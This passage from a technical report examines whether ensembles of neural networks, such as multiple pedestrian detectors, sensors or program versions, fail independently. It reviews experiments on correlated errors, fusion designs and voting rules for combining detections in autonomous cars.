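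Low disagreement also limits the any-member rule, as it does any other rule for combining answers, because networks can correct each other only when they disagree. When two networks give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is right. If both have error rate p and they disagree on a share D of scenes, both are wrong in a share p − D/2 of them. With 10 percent errors and 9 percent disagreement, both are wrong in 5.5 percent of scenes.

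### Theory and newer results

Some mathematical results favour a single model too. They concern *random-feature models*, simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier weights stay random. The expected squared error of an average of K such models is

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{K}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible random weights, and variance measures how far individual models scatter around that average. Adding models reduces the error from variance, but if the total size is fixed, each model must be smaller and therefore less accurate.

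*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves that one large model always outperforms several smaller ones with the same total number of parameters, if the developer tunes the penalty on large weights optimally. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that when the smaller models are each large enough to fit the training data exactly, their average makes nearly the same predictions as one model of their combined size, so the choice hardly affects accuracy. Neither proof covers networks that learn their own features, as pedestrian detectors do.

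Work from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the case for a single model, at least in language modelling. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the training text at 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and increased computation. They estimate that the loss would approach 3.43 for an ever larger single model, and 3.34 for an ensemble with ever more 300-million-parameter models. An ensemble of three such models has a lower loss than the single model's limit. The same might hold for rare traffic scenes, where a developer can buy more computation more easily than more examples.

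The same researchers trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, a technique known as *distillation*. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. A carmaker could likewise train several detectors and install one network distilled from them. But that network would have a single output, so the car could no longer act on a correct detection made by only one of several detectors.

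It is unsettled whether ensembles also outperform larger single models when total size or training computation is equal. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) made this comparison in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* and found that most ensembles still had the higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. With larger models, the disagreement among members shrinks more slowly than the part of the loss that better models could remove. They therefore predict that ensembles will overtake single models beyond some size, and they already observed this on specialised material such as music and chess games.

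*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that ensembles beat a single model at large budgets when the researchers capped the single model's width. A single model allowed to be 16 times wider beat those ensembles. Packing an ensemble into one network does not necessarily help either. BatchEnsemble gives each member only a small adjustment to a shared set of weights, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that it performs much like an ordinary single network.

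### Larger safety filters that missed more hazards

A driving experiment shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. In *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) studied *safety filters*, which judge whether a planned driving action is safe and correct it if not. They used six-camera images of simulated accidents and safe drives, and labelled the actions in the last five frames before each collision as unsafe.

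Each filter had a pretrained vision network, which the researchers left unchanged, and a small trainable part that made the safety judgement. They compared ensembles of five filters with single filters whose trainable part had more layers and about eight times as many parameters. The table shows the results for one training method. The first two rows are averages over five filters.

| Filter | Safe actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
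|---|---|---|
| Single filter, original size | 74.3% | 67.1% |
| Single filter, deeper | 82.3% | 57.5% |
| Ensemble, majority vote | 75.2% | 68.8% |
| Ensemble, plain average | 76.4% | 68.8% |
| Ensemble, weighted average | 74.5% | 72.0% |

Accepting an unsafe action is a miss, and rejecting a safe one is a false alarm. The deeper filters missed 43 percent of the unsafe actions, compared with 28 to 31 percent for the ensembles. Overall accuracy would not reveal this difference, because most driving is safe. If 5 percent of actions were unsafe, the deeper filter would be right 81 percent of the time and the weighted ensemble 74 percent. The ensemble would have the higher overall accuracy only if more than about a third of actions were unsafe.

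The result is weak evidence against larger networks in general. The deeper filters' accuracy on unsafe actions had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and Tabbara and Sibai suspect that these filters overfitted, learning peculiarities of the limited training data. Enlarging the trainable part also failed to improve the vision network. Ensembles can show the same imbalance. Five filters built on a different vision network, CLIP, recognised 85.2 percent of safe actions but only 59.5 percent of unsafe ones by majority vote. Part of the difference may therefore come from how readily a filter calls an action unsafe, which developers can adjust.

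### Early and late fusion

With several kinds of sensor, a developer can still choose a single network. In *early fusion*, one network receives the data from all sensors and produces one list of objects. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their finished detections. (Many designs fall in between and merge the sensors' data partway through the network.)

Early fusion can use evidence that is too weak for any single-sensor detector. A pedestrian in dark clothing may appear as a faint shape in the camera image and a few points in the lidar scan. Separate camera and lidar detectors might both score the pedestrian below their confidence thresholds, while a network that takes both inputs could learn that the combination usually means a person.

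The model of normally distributed scores from the previous section gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose two independent detectors each have a 10 percent miss rate at a 5 percent false alarm rate, and the developer allows the combined system a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Combination | Misses |
|---|---|
| One detector alone | 27% |
| Either detector reports a pedestrian | 13% |
| Both detectors report a pedestrian | 10% |
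| Sum of the two scores exceeds a threshold | 3.5% |

Late fusion can also achieve the last result if the detectors pass on their scores for weak candidates, but it cannot recover what they have discarded. Supporters of jointly trained driving systems extend this argument to planning. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes how a failure to detect a vehicle can spread to the planning and control software and cause a collision. In a jointly trained system, the planner could respond to faint evidence that a separate detector would have discarded.

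Early fusion has its own drawbacks. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, notes that fusion detectors typically need the most memory and bandwidth because they maintain separate features for each type of sensor. They also have to synchronise the sensors and handle faults. If a lidar fails, a separate camera detector is unaffected, but a joint network's input changes, and the network may fail on images it would otherwise have handled well.

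### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Some developers, such as Tesla, go further and rely on cameras alone. The argument for this is that when a second type of sensor disagrees with the cameras, the car has to choose between them. If it always follows the cameras, the other sensor is useless. If it brakes whenever either detects something, it brakes for the false alarms of both. The Tempe crash shows that such conflicts can do harm, since the switch from a radar-based to a lidar-based classification erased the woman's earlier positions.

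The case for several sensors is that their disagreement is useful information, which is lost when a sensor is removed even though the error remains. When two sensors disagree, a car can also weigh both reports instead of choosing one. Suppose the camera and lidar detectors each miss 10 percent of pedestrians and give false alarms in 5 percent of scenes without pedestrians, their errors are independent, and one scene in a hundred contains a pedestrian. If only the lidar detector reports somebody, the probability of a pedestrian is 1.9 percent. If the camera detector misses 60 percent of pedestrians at night, the same disagreement then gives a probability of 10 percent, because the lack of a camera detection is weaker evidence that nobody is there.

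This answer works only if the developer knows how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions. But the Tempe crash is weak evidence against a second sensor, because a camera-only system could also discard a person's earlier positions when it reclassifies them.

The choice of sensors is separate from the choice between one network and several. A camera-only car can run an ensemble, and a car with lidar can feed all its sensor data into one network. Mobileye's True Redundancy combines several sensors with late fusion.

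### What a single network gives up

With only one network, all the k-out-of-n accuracies are the same number. The developer can still trade misses for false alarms by moving the confidence threshold, as Feifel and colleagues did. But if the network reports an empty road with high confidence, the car has no other network's output that could reveal a mistake or show that the scene is difficult.

The developer of a single network also has to test it as a whole, to the full safety standard the car requires. The developer cannot reduce the testing in the way Mobileye proposes for its three subsystems, but does not have to show that subsystems fail almost independently.

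## Whether networks fail on the same inputs

An extra network prevents a miss only when it succeeds on an input on which the others fail. How often that happens depends on how much the networks' failures overlap. Software engineers studied this kind of overlap in ordinary programs in the 1980s.

### Independently written programs

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs from one specification. The system runs them all and acts on the majority's output. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but interest has been mostly limited to safety-critical systems because each extra version costs about as much as the first.

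The k-out-of-n approach was inspired by redundant hardware, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why the comparison is doubtful. Hardware parts wear out, and if they fail independently, a spare greatly improves reliability. But software fails because of design mistakes, and several teams can make the same mistake.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers. If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict how often two or more failed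 on the same input. The versions were very reliable individually, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that they failed together on substantially more inputs than independence predicts.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for the problem they had set, and a single program is a narrow basis for a general rule. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. They also find the other arguments for independence too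 weak.

### Why difficult inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee proved in a 1985 report for NASA that programs can fail together even if their programmers share no misunderstanding and never meet. Their argument assumes only that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two teams each write a version of the same program, and both versions have the following failure rates.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | One given version fails | Both versions fail |
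|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |

Each version fails on 5 percent of all inputs, so if their failures were independent over all inputs, both would fail on 0.25 percent. In fact, both fail on 25 percent of the hard tenth of inputs, which is 2.5 percent of all inputs and ten times the predicted rate. The versions fail independently on any given input, but both tend to fail on the hard ones, so their errors have a correlation of 0.47 over all inputs.

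In general, let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x, and let p be its average over all inputs. The probability that two versions both fail is

$$E[\theta^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance in difficulty is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in practice joint failures are more common than independence predicts. The beta-binomial model from earlier in this report has the same structure but also assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution.

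Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later let each version have its own difficulty function. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, describe their model and apply its reasoning to neural networks. If two development methods A and B find different inputs hard, the probability of a joint failure becomes

$$p_A\,p_B+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

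and the covariance can be negative. Suppose a camera network fails on half of all dark scenes and a lidar network on half of all snowy ones. If a tenth of the scenes are dark, another tenth are snowy and none are both, each network fails on 5 percent of scenes, but they never fail together.

Two methods can have very different difficulty functions and still both do worse in fog, so Rosales and colleagues go too far in stating that differing difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures. A developer needs to know which design choices change the inputs that are hard for a network.

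### Early work on neural ensembles

*Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) brought these ideas to neural networks. It defines four levels of diversity by how an ensemble's failures coincide on a test set. Each level corresponds to a statement about k-out-of-n accuracy, given here for an odd number of members.

| Level | Failures on the test set | k-out-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|
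| 1 | No input defeats more than one network | $A_{n-1}=1$ |
| 2 | Some inputs defeat several networks, but a majority is always right | $A_{(n+1)/2}=1$ |
| 3 | The majority is sometimes wrong, but at least one network is always right | $A_1=1$ |
| 4 | Some inputs defeat every network | $A_1<1$ |

The researchers tested several ways of making networks differ on simulated data from a ship's diesel engine. The networks had to recognise whether the engine injected its fuel too early, too late or at the right time. Some received the pressure inside the cylinder, some the temperature and some both. They were trained on nine separate sets of 150 examples, with nine different sets of starting weights for each training set.

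| Networks compared | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pressure data, different starting weights | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Pressure and temperature | At most 0.40, mostly near 0 |
| Pressure and both measurements | At most 0.62 |
| Temperature and both measurements | At most 0.77 |

Networks that differed only in their starting weights were nearly copies of one another. Networks that received different measurements often failed almost independently, but they failed less independently when one also received the other's measurement. This matters for a car that backs up a camera-and-lidar network with a camera-only network, since both depend on the camera.

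The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The networks were about 98 percent accurate on the main test set of 314 examples, so each made only five or six errors, and the correlations could have changed considerably if a few of those errors had fallen on other inputs. Most of the pressure and temperature networks were also trained on different examples, which may account for part of the drop.

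### Pairs of image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues ran similar comparisons in 2021 on two collections of small images. EMNIST contains handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR-10 contains the tiny pictures described earlier. They trained pairs of networks and varied three things:

- **Training data:** both networks learned from the same half of the data, or each learned from a different half.
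- **Architecture:** both networks had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, or one of them had a third.
- **Initialisation:** both networks drew their starting weights from the same type of random distribution, or from two different types.

This gives eight combinations, and the researchers trained each one ten times. Architecture and initialisation made almost no difference to the error correlation, which was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for pictures when the networks had the same training data. Separate training data lowered it to 0.57 or 0.58 for letters and to 0.65 or 0.66 for pictures. Statistical tests rejected independence in every case.

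The networks trained on separate data had lower correlations but were also less accurate, so they may not have failed together less often. The last column of the next table gives an estimate of how often both networks were wrong, calculated with the formula for two members, $p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$.

| Images | Training data | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Both wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
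| Letters | Same | 91% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 90% | 0.57–0.58 | 6.3–6.5% |
| Pictures | Same | 72% | 0.73–0.74 | 22–23% |
| Pictures | Separate | 66% | 0.65–0.66 | 26% |

Training the networks on separate data therefore left the rate of joint failures almost unchanged for letters and raised it for pictures. A developer who chose the pair with the lower correlation would have gained little or nothing under the any-member rule. It is unclear why accuracy fell, because the researchers state that every network trained on half of the data to make the comparison fair.

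The architecture result is also limited, because adding one convolutional layer to a small network is a minor change. Very different designs might still fail on different images.

### Confident errors

If difficulty causes the correlation, it should disappear among equally difficult images. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to check this using the *entropy* of each network's class probabilities, which is low when one class has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many classes. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by the sum of the two networks' entropies.

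In the most uncertain group, the error correlation for letters was 0.43 to 0.45 when the networks had the same training data and 0.25 to 0.28 when they had separate data. For pictures it was between 0.23 and 0.36. In the most confident group, the correlation was 0.99 or 1.0 in every case, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too.

This does not refute the Eckhardt-Lee argument, because entropy measures how uncertain the networks are, not how hard the image is. A badly written "g" that looks exactly like a "q" is very hard, but both networks may confidently read it as a "q". A wrong label in the test set would have the same effect. In both cases, the system could not detect the error from low confidence or from disagreement between the networks.

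### A penalty for making the same mistake

The researchers then tried to train the correlation away. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss that applies whenever one network is wrong. If that network chose class c, and the other network gives c a probability of q, the penalty is

$$-\log(1-q)$$

Suppose the first network reads a "q" as a "g". The penalty is 2.3 if the second network gives "g" a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if it gives "g" a probability of 0.1. Training therefore pushes each network away from the other's mistakes. A weight λ controls how much the penalty counts compared with the ordinary loss.

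The penalty discourages the networks from giving the same wrong answer, but they can still give different wrong answers. For example, the second network can avoid the penalty by misreading the letter as a "y". In a yes/no task, the second network can avoid repeating the first's mistake only by being right. The method might therefore work better for deciding whether a pedestrian is present, but the experiments did not include such a task.

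With two networks, raising λ from 0 to 200 lowered the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but it also lowered average accuracy from over 91 percent to about 72 percent. The best result came at a λ of 7.5 and a correlation of about 0.5, where "joint accuracy" rose by almost one point from 93.5 percent. The text defines joint accuracy there as the accuracy of the pooled answer, but the gain is probably in $A_1$. The starting value equals the $A_1$ from the formula for two members, and it is higher than the 92 percent that two pooled networks reached in the next experiment.

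The same penalty reduced the correlation in the most uncertain group of letters from 0.44 to 0.07. In the most confident groups, where errors are hardest to notice, the correlation stayed at or near 1.

### Five networks on handwritten letters

For five networks, Gottschalk and colleagues added up the penalties for all ten pairs. The table shows averages over 30 runs. In the "separate" row, they trained each network on its own, without a common loss.

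| λ | Error correlation | Average accuracy | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ | $A_4$ | $A_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
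| 100 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Without the penalty, all five networks failed together on about one letter in 25. If their errors were independent, five networks of the same accuracy would all fail on about one letter in 200,000.

At λ = 10, the penalty raised $A_1$ by one point, which removed roughly a quarter of the joint failures, though rounding makes that fraction uncertain. But it also lowered the share of letters that all five networks read correctly from 86 to 76 percent. At λ = 100, every value was worse than without the penalty. One network remained 91 percent accurate, while the other four fell to between 39 and 73 percent.

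Training could reduce the correlation further, even to zero, but $A_1$ peaked at a correlation of about 0.4 and declined as it fell further. A different penalty that directly targeted the correlation made it negative but improved $A_1$ even less. This is because correlation compares joint failures with the number expected from the members' error rates, so training can lower it by adding errors that only one network makes, without removing any joint failures.

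### Reading the letters table correctly

The preprint's results for these networks can mislead in two ways. Each cell pairs the pooled accuracy of only the first k networks with the k-out-of-5 accuracy of all five. At λ = 100, for instance, the cell for k = 1 is "0.73 / 0.93". The first figure is the accuracy of the first network alone, and the second is the share of letters that at least one of the five networks got right. A reader could mistake the 73 percent for the pooled accuracy of all five, which is given in the last row and was 90 percent.

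The other problem is that the values in the "theoretical" column do not fit the stated accuracy of 92.45 percent or any other accuracy. A fair benchmark has to start from the average accuracy of the individual networks, which is 91.4 percent for the separately trained ones. The 92.45 percent figure is instead the average accuracy of the pooled answers.

| k | Measured | Printed benchmark | Formula at 92.45% | Formula at 91.4% |
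|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

With the correction, the real networks fall 4 points short of independent ones at k = 4, instead of beating them by 18 points as in the printed column. At k = 3 the shortfall grows from 4 to 7 points, and at k = 5 the advantage shrinks from 53 to 21 points. Correlated errors therefore help only when all five networks have to be right.

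The researchers' main conclusion survives, because it concerns k = 1 and k = 2, where the printed values are nearly correct.

### Five views of the same digit

The best results came from the experiment with three-dimensional digits, in which each network received a different view. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated every digit by five fixed angles and flattened each view into a two-dimensional image, to imitate a car with several sensors. The table compares these networks with the separately trained letter networks.

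| | Letters, same images | Digits, five views |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Error correlation | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| At least one right | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| All five right | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Pooled answer of the first network only | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Pooled answer of all five | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Networks that were wrong on a quarter of their inputs therefore failed together slightly less often than networks wrong on a tenth. The pooled figures for the first k networks show what each additional member contributes. The other four networks added one point for letters and 19 points for digits.

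Even so, all five networks failed together on 3 percent of the digits, about 30 times the rate for independent networks. The penalty no longer helped. At λ = 10 it reduced the correlation only from 0.24 to 0.22, and $A_1$ fell by a point.

Part of the improvement may only offset a handicap that the experiment created. Flattening a digit from an awkward angle discards information, so each network does badly alone, which leaves more room for pooling to help. The experiment does not include a single network that receives all five views at once, which might match or beat the pooled 89 percent. The two columns also come from different tasks, so the views do not account for all of the difference between them.

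### From small images to pedestrian detectors

These networks had two or three convolutional layers and classified images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. A detector in a car is far larger and has to find people in a crowded street. The exact correlations will not hold for such a detector, but the Eckhardt-Lee argument applies to any task in which some inputs are harder than others.

Pedestrian detection is such a task. Suppose that five detectors each had BGCNet's miss rates of 6.1 percent for clearly visible pedestrians and 43.9 percent for heavily hidden ones. Suppose also that 30 percent of pedestrians were heavily hidden and the rest clearly visible, and that the detectors failed independently within each group. The difference between the groups alone would produce a correlation of 0.21 between any two detectors' errors. All five detectors would miss 0.5 percent of pedestrians, about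 30 times as many as if they had the same overall miss rate but failed independently across all pedestrians. Darkness, distance and unusual clothing would increase the correlation.

Nagao and Machida's results for five detectors of different design are more direct evidence. On nearly three quarters of the images where their first detector failed, the other four all failed too. But this count treats any error in an image as a failure on the whole image, so two detectors that missed different people in the same image would count as failing together. Counting by pedestrian would give a lower figure.

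Varying the design of larger classifiers helps less than one might hope. In 2023, Rosales and colleagues tested all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks of widely different kinds, including convolutional networks and transformers. They used ImageNet and four altered versions of its photographs, with added lines, water drops and similar disturbances.

Voting made the great majority of groups less accurate than their best member on the ordinary photographs. Averaging the outputs worked better, but many groups were still less accurate than their best member, on both ordinary and altered photographs. The choice of network mattered more. Adding lines to the photographs reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a convolutional network, from 76 to 35 percent, while DeiT, a transformer, fell only from 83 to 64 percent.

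Rosales and colleagues compared each group's combined answer with its best member's answer, which is a demanding standard when one of the three is much stronger than the others. They did not report how often all three failed, so a developer cannot tell how an any-member rule would perform.

Mixing designs did produce more varied answers, as measured by an index that is 0 when all members agree and rises as their answers spread out. For a group with mixed designs, the index on misclassified images was 0.51 for ordinary photographs and 0.77 for photographs with added lines. With a thousand classes, networks that fail on the same image can still give different wrong answers, and the system can treat their disagreement as a warning. This benefit largely disappears in detection, because networks that all miss a pedestrian give the same wrong answer.

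### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code reports that people have started to experiment with N-version programming again. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* studies the same question as the 1986 experiment on a much larger scale. The researchers had twelve language models write programs for 224 competition problems, in five programming languages and with three kinds of instruction. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

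If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is $F_iF_j/T$. The study's score is the actual number minus the expected number, with this difference divided by its standard deviation. If one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, the expected number is 1.2. If the second program fails all three tests that the first one fails, the score is 2.4.

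The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The researchers conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. But the score also grows with the number of tests, $T$, because it equals the error correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{T-1}$. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases on average, so the two scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 and just under 0.8. The difference in correlation between ordinary inputs and edge cases is therefore much smaller than the difference in scores.

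These correlations are close to those of the small image classifiers, but the two sets are not strictly comparable because the code study calculates its correlations within each problem and only for programs that fail at least one test.

Voting only slightly raised the share of cases in which all tests were passed, from 88 percent for single programs to 90 percent for majorities of three and 91 percent for majorities of five. The table compares these gains with those expected if the programs failed independently.

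| Source of the programs | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same language model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two language models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same kind of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Mixing language models helped most, and varying the instructions made little difference. With five programs, the least correlated pair of models achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the strongest model alone. Programs from the best pair passed all tests 97 percent of the time, while programs from GPT-OSS, one of the two models in that pair, passed 98 percent of the time without a vote.

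The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault: they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the task depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Likewise, two detection networks may miss different people in a test set and still share a weakness, such as relying on the outline of the legs, that makes both miss a person in a long coat.

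The evidence is limited because programs and image networks fail for different reasons. Most of the twelve models were also small or old in 2026. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models may do better. However, competition problems have precise specifications, while a pedestrian detector is specified only by its labelled examples. If two developers use the same labels, any mistakes in them affect both networks.

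### Faults that affect several sensors

The 1997 and 2021 experiments both suggest that using different sensors is the best way to make networks fail on different inputs. The 1997 experiment used pressure and temperature readings from a simulated engine, and the 2021 experiment used five clean views of a digit, so neither included the effects of weather.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list the known faults of cameras, lidar and radar and state which sensors each one affects. Many affect all three:

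- rain and snow, which weaken or scatter the signals
- dust and smoke in the air
- mud or insects on the sensor's cover
- vibration that shifts the sensors' positions relative to one another
- timing errors, which make the sensors' data refer to different moments

Fog affects cameras and lidar but hardly radar. Other faults are specific to one type of sensor, such as radar echoes that bounce off a wall and create a "ghost" object.

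A fault that can affect every type of sensor may not affect them all at once. Snow falls on the whole car, and mud from one puddle may cover several sensors, but an insect usually blocks only one. Possenti and colleagues do not measure how often the sensors fail together, or how badly. Radar copes with bad weather much better than cameras, so a snowfall that blinds the camera may only slightly shorten the radar's range.

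Even a rare shared condition can make detectors fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in five in heavy snow, independently within each kind of weather. If one pedestrian in a hundred appears in heavy snow, each detector misses 0.3 percent of pedestrians overall. If these misses were independent overall, all three detectors would miss about one pedestrian in 37 million. They actually all miss one in 12,500, almost always in the snow. If the car did not drive in heavy snow, the figure would fall to one in a billion.

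## Whether a system can act on the one network that is right

A car with five detectors has five lists of boxes with confidence scores, and a fixed rule must turn them into one list. The ensemble's 1-out-of-n accuracy is usually higher than the accuracy of that final list, because the rule sometimes discards the only correct answer. Measuring this loss requires counting by object, since most street images contain several objects.

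### Counting by object

Nagao and Machida give the example of two detectors and an image with three objects. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. Neither detector gets the whole image right, so if we count by image, coverage and certainty are both 0. If we count by object, coverage is 2/3, the share of objects that at least one detector finds, and certainty is 1/3, the share that both find.

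The image-level measures are called Cov and Cer. Let S be the set of test images and $E_i$ the set of images on which member i makes any error:

$$\mathrm{Cov}=1-\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i|}{|S|},\qquad \mathrm{Cer}=1-\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i|}{|S|}$$

Cov is $A_1$ and Cer is $A_n$, with the whole image as the input. For the object-level versions, let O(x) contain every labelled object in image x and every false alarm that any member raises there. Let $E_i(x)$ contain the objects that member i misses and the false alarms it raises. Then

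$$\mathrm{Cov\_OD}=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

$$\mathrm{Cer\_OD}=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

where the fraction is 0 for an image with no objects and no false alarms. Both formulas average over images, so a lone pedestrian on an empty road has as much weight as twenty people at a crossing.

Cov_OD can rise while the accuracy of the any-member rule falls. If only one detector raises a false alarm, the others correctly report nothing at that spot, so the false alarm counts as covered. Suppose the first detector in the example also reports seven objects that do not exist. O(x) now has ten items, and the dog is the only one that both detectors get wrong, so Cov_OD rises from 0.67 to 0.9. The any-member rule would output all seven false alarms, and its accuracy, measured as hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false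 alarms, would fall from 0.67 to 0.2.

A high Cov_OD therefore means that for most items at least one detector is right, either by reporting a real object or by not reporting a false one. No simple rule can both accept a real object that only one detector reports and reject a false one that some detectors don't report.

### Cameras and detectors in a driving simulator

Nagao and Machida measured these quantities on images from CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the correct box for every object. They built two kinds of ensemble. One ran a small detector, YOLOv8n, on 2,000 images from each of up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart across the front of the car. The other ran up to five detectors of different designs on the images from the central camera.

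To combine the outputs, they grouped overlapping boxes of the same class and applied three rules from Casado-García and Heras, in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*:

- **Affirmative voting** keeps every group, even if it contains only one detector's box. This is the any-member rule.
- **Consensus voting** keeps a group if enough detectors contributed to it. Casado-García and Heras require more than half of them. Nagao and Machida require at least half, so two out of four are enough.
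- **Unanimous voting** keeps a group only if every detector contributed to it.

They scored the resulting lists by *mean average precision* (mAP). To compute it, testers rank all boxes of one class by confidence and record precision and recall at each step down the list. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

| Ensemble | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
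|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, central camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Two cameras | 0.845 | 0.765 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.332 |
| Five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Two detectors | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| Four detectors | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Five detectors | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Going from one camera to five raises Cov_OD by 10 points but lowers affirmative mAP by more than 13. Going from one detector to five raises Cov_OD by 15 points and affirmative mAP by only four. The difference between Cov_OD and mAP in a single row means little because the two use different scales. Even a single detector, which no other detector can outvote, scores 0.806 on Cov_OD and 0.522 on mAP.

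The first row is also a weak baseline. RetinaNet, one of the five detectors, reached an mAP of 0.588 alone, higher than affirmative voting with all five. In the table, only consensus voting with four detectors did better than RetinaNet. A developer who knew only the Cov_OD values would have expected five detectors to do far better.

The camera results probably exaggerate the loss. The study compared every camera's detections with the objects visible to the central camera, and YOLOv8n's mAP fell from 0.522 on that camera to 0.206 and 0.243 on the two outermost ones. It attributes the decline to objects that appear displaced or hidden from the side. Displacement alone could explain much of it. If two cameras point straight ahead and stand 60 centimetres apart, a pedestrian half a metre wide appears shifted by more than their own width, at any distance. Unless the system corrects for this shift,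 the outer camera's accurate box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as a miss.

### Choosing members by coverage

Nagao and Machida then added two more versions of YOLO and tested all 21 pairs and 35 trios from the seven detectors. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with mAP across the trios.

| Measure | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cov_OD | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
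| Cer_OD | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Cov_OD minus Cer_OD | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

They advise developers to prefer affirmative or consensus voting when Cov_OD is high or far above Cer_OD, and unanimous voting when Cer_OD is high. The first half of this advice fits their data, although the 35 trios share the same seven detectors and are far from independent evidence. The second half does not fit, because unanimous voting had the lowest mAP in all 21 pairs and all 35 trios, whatever their Cer_OD. Affirmative voting had the highest mAP in 31 of the trios.

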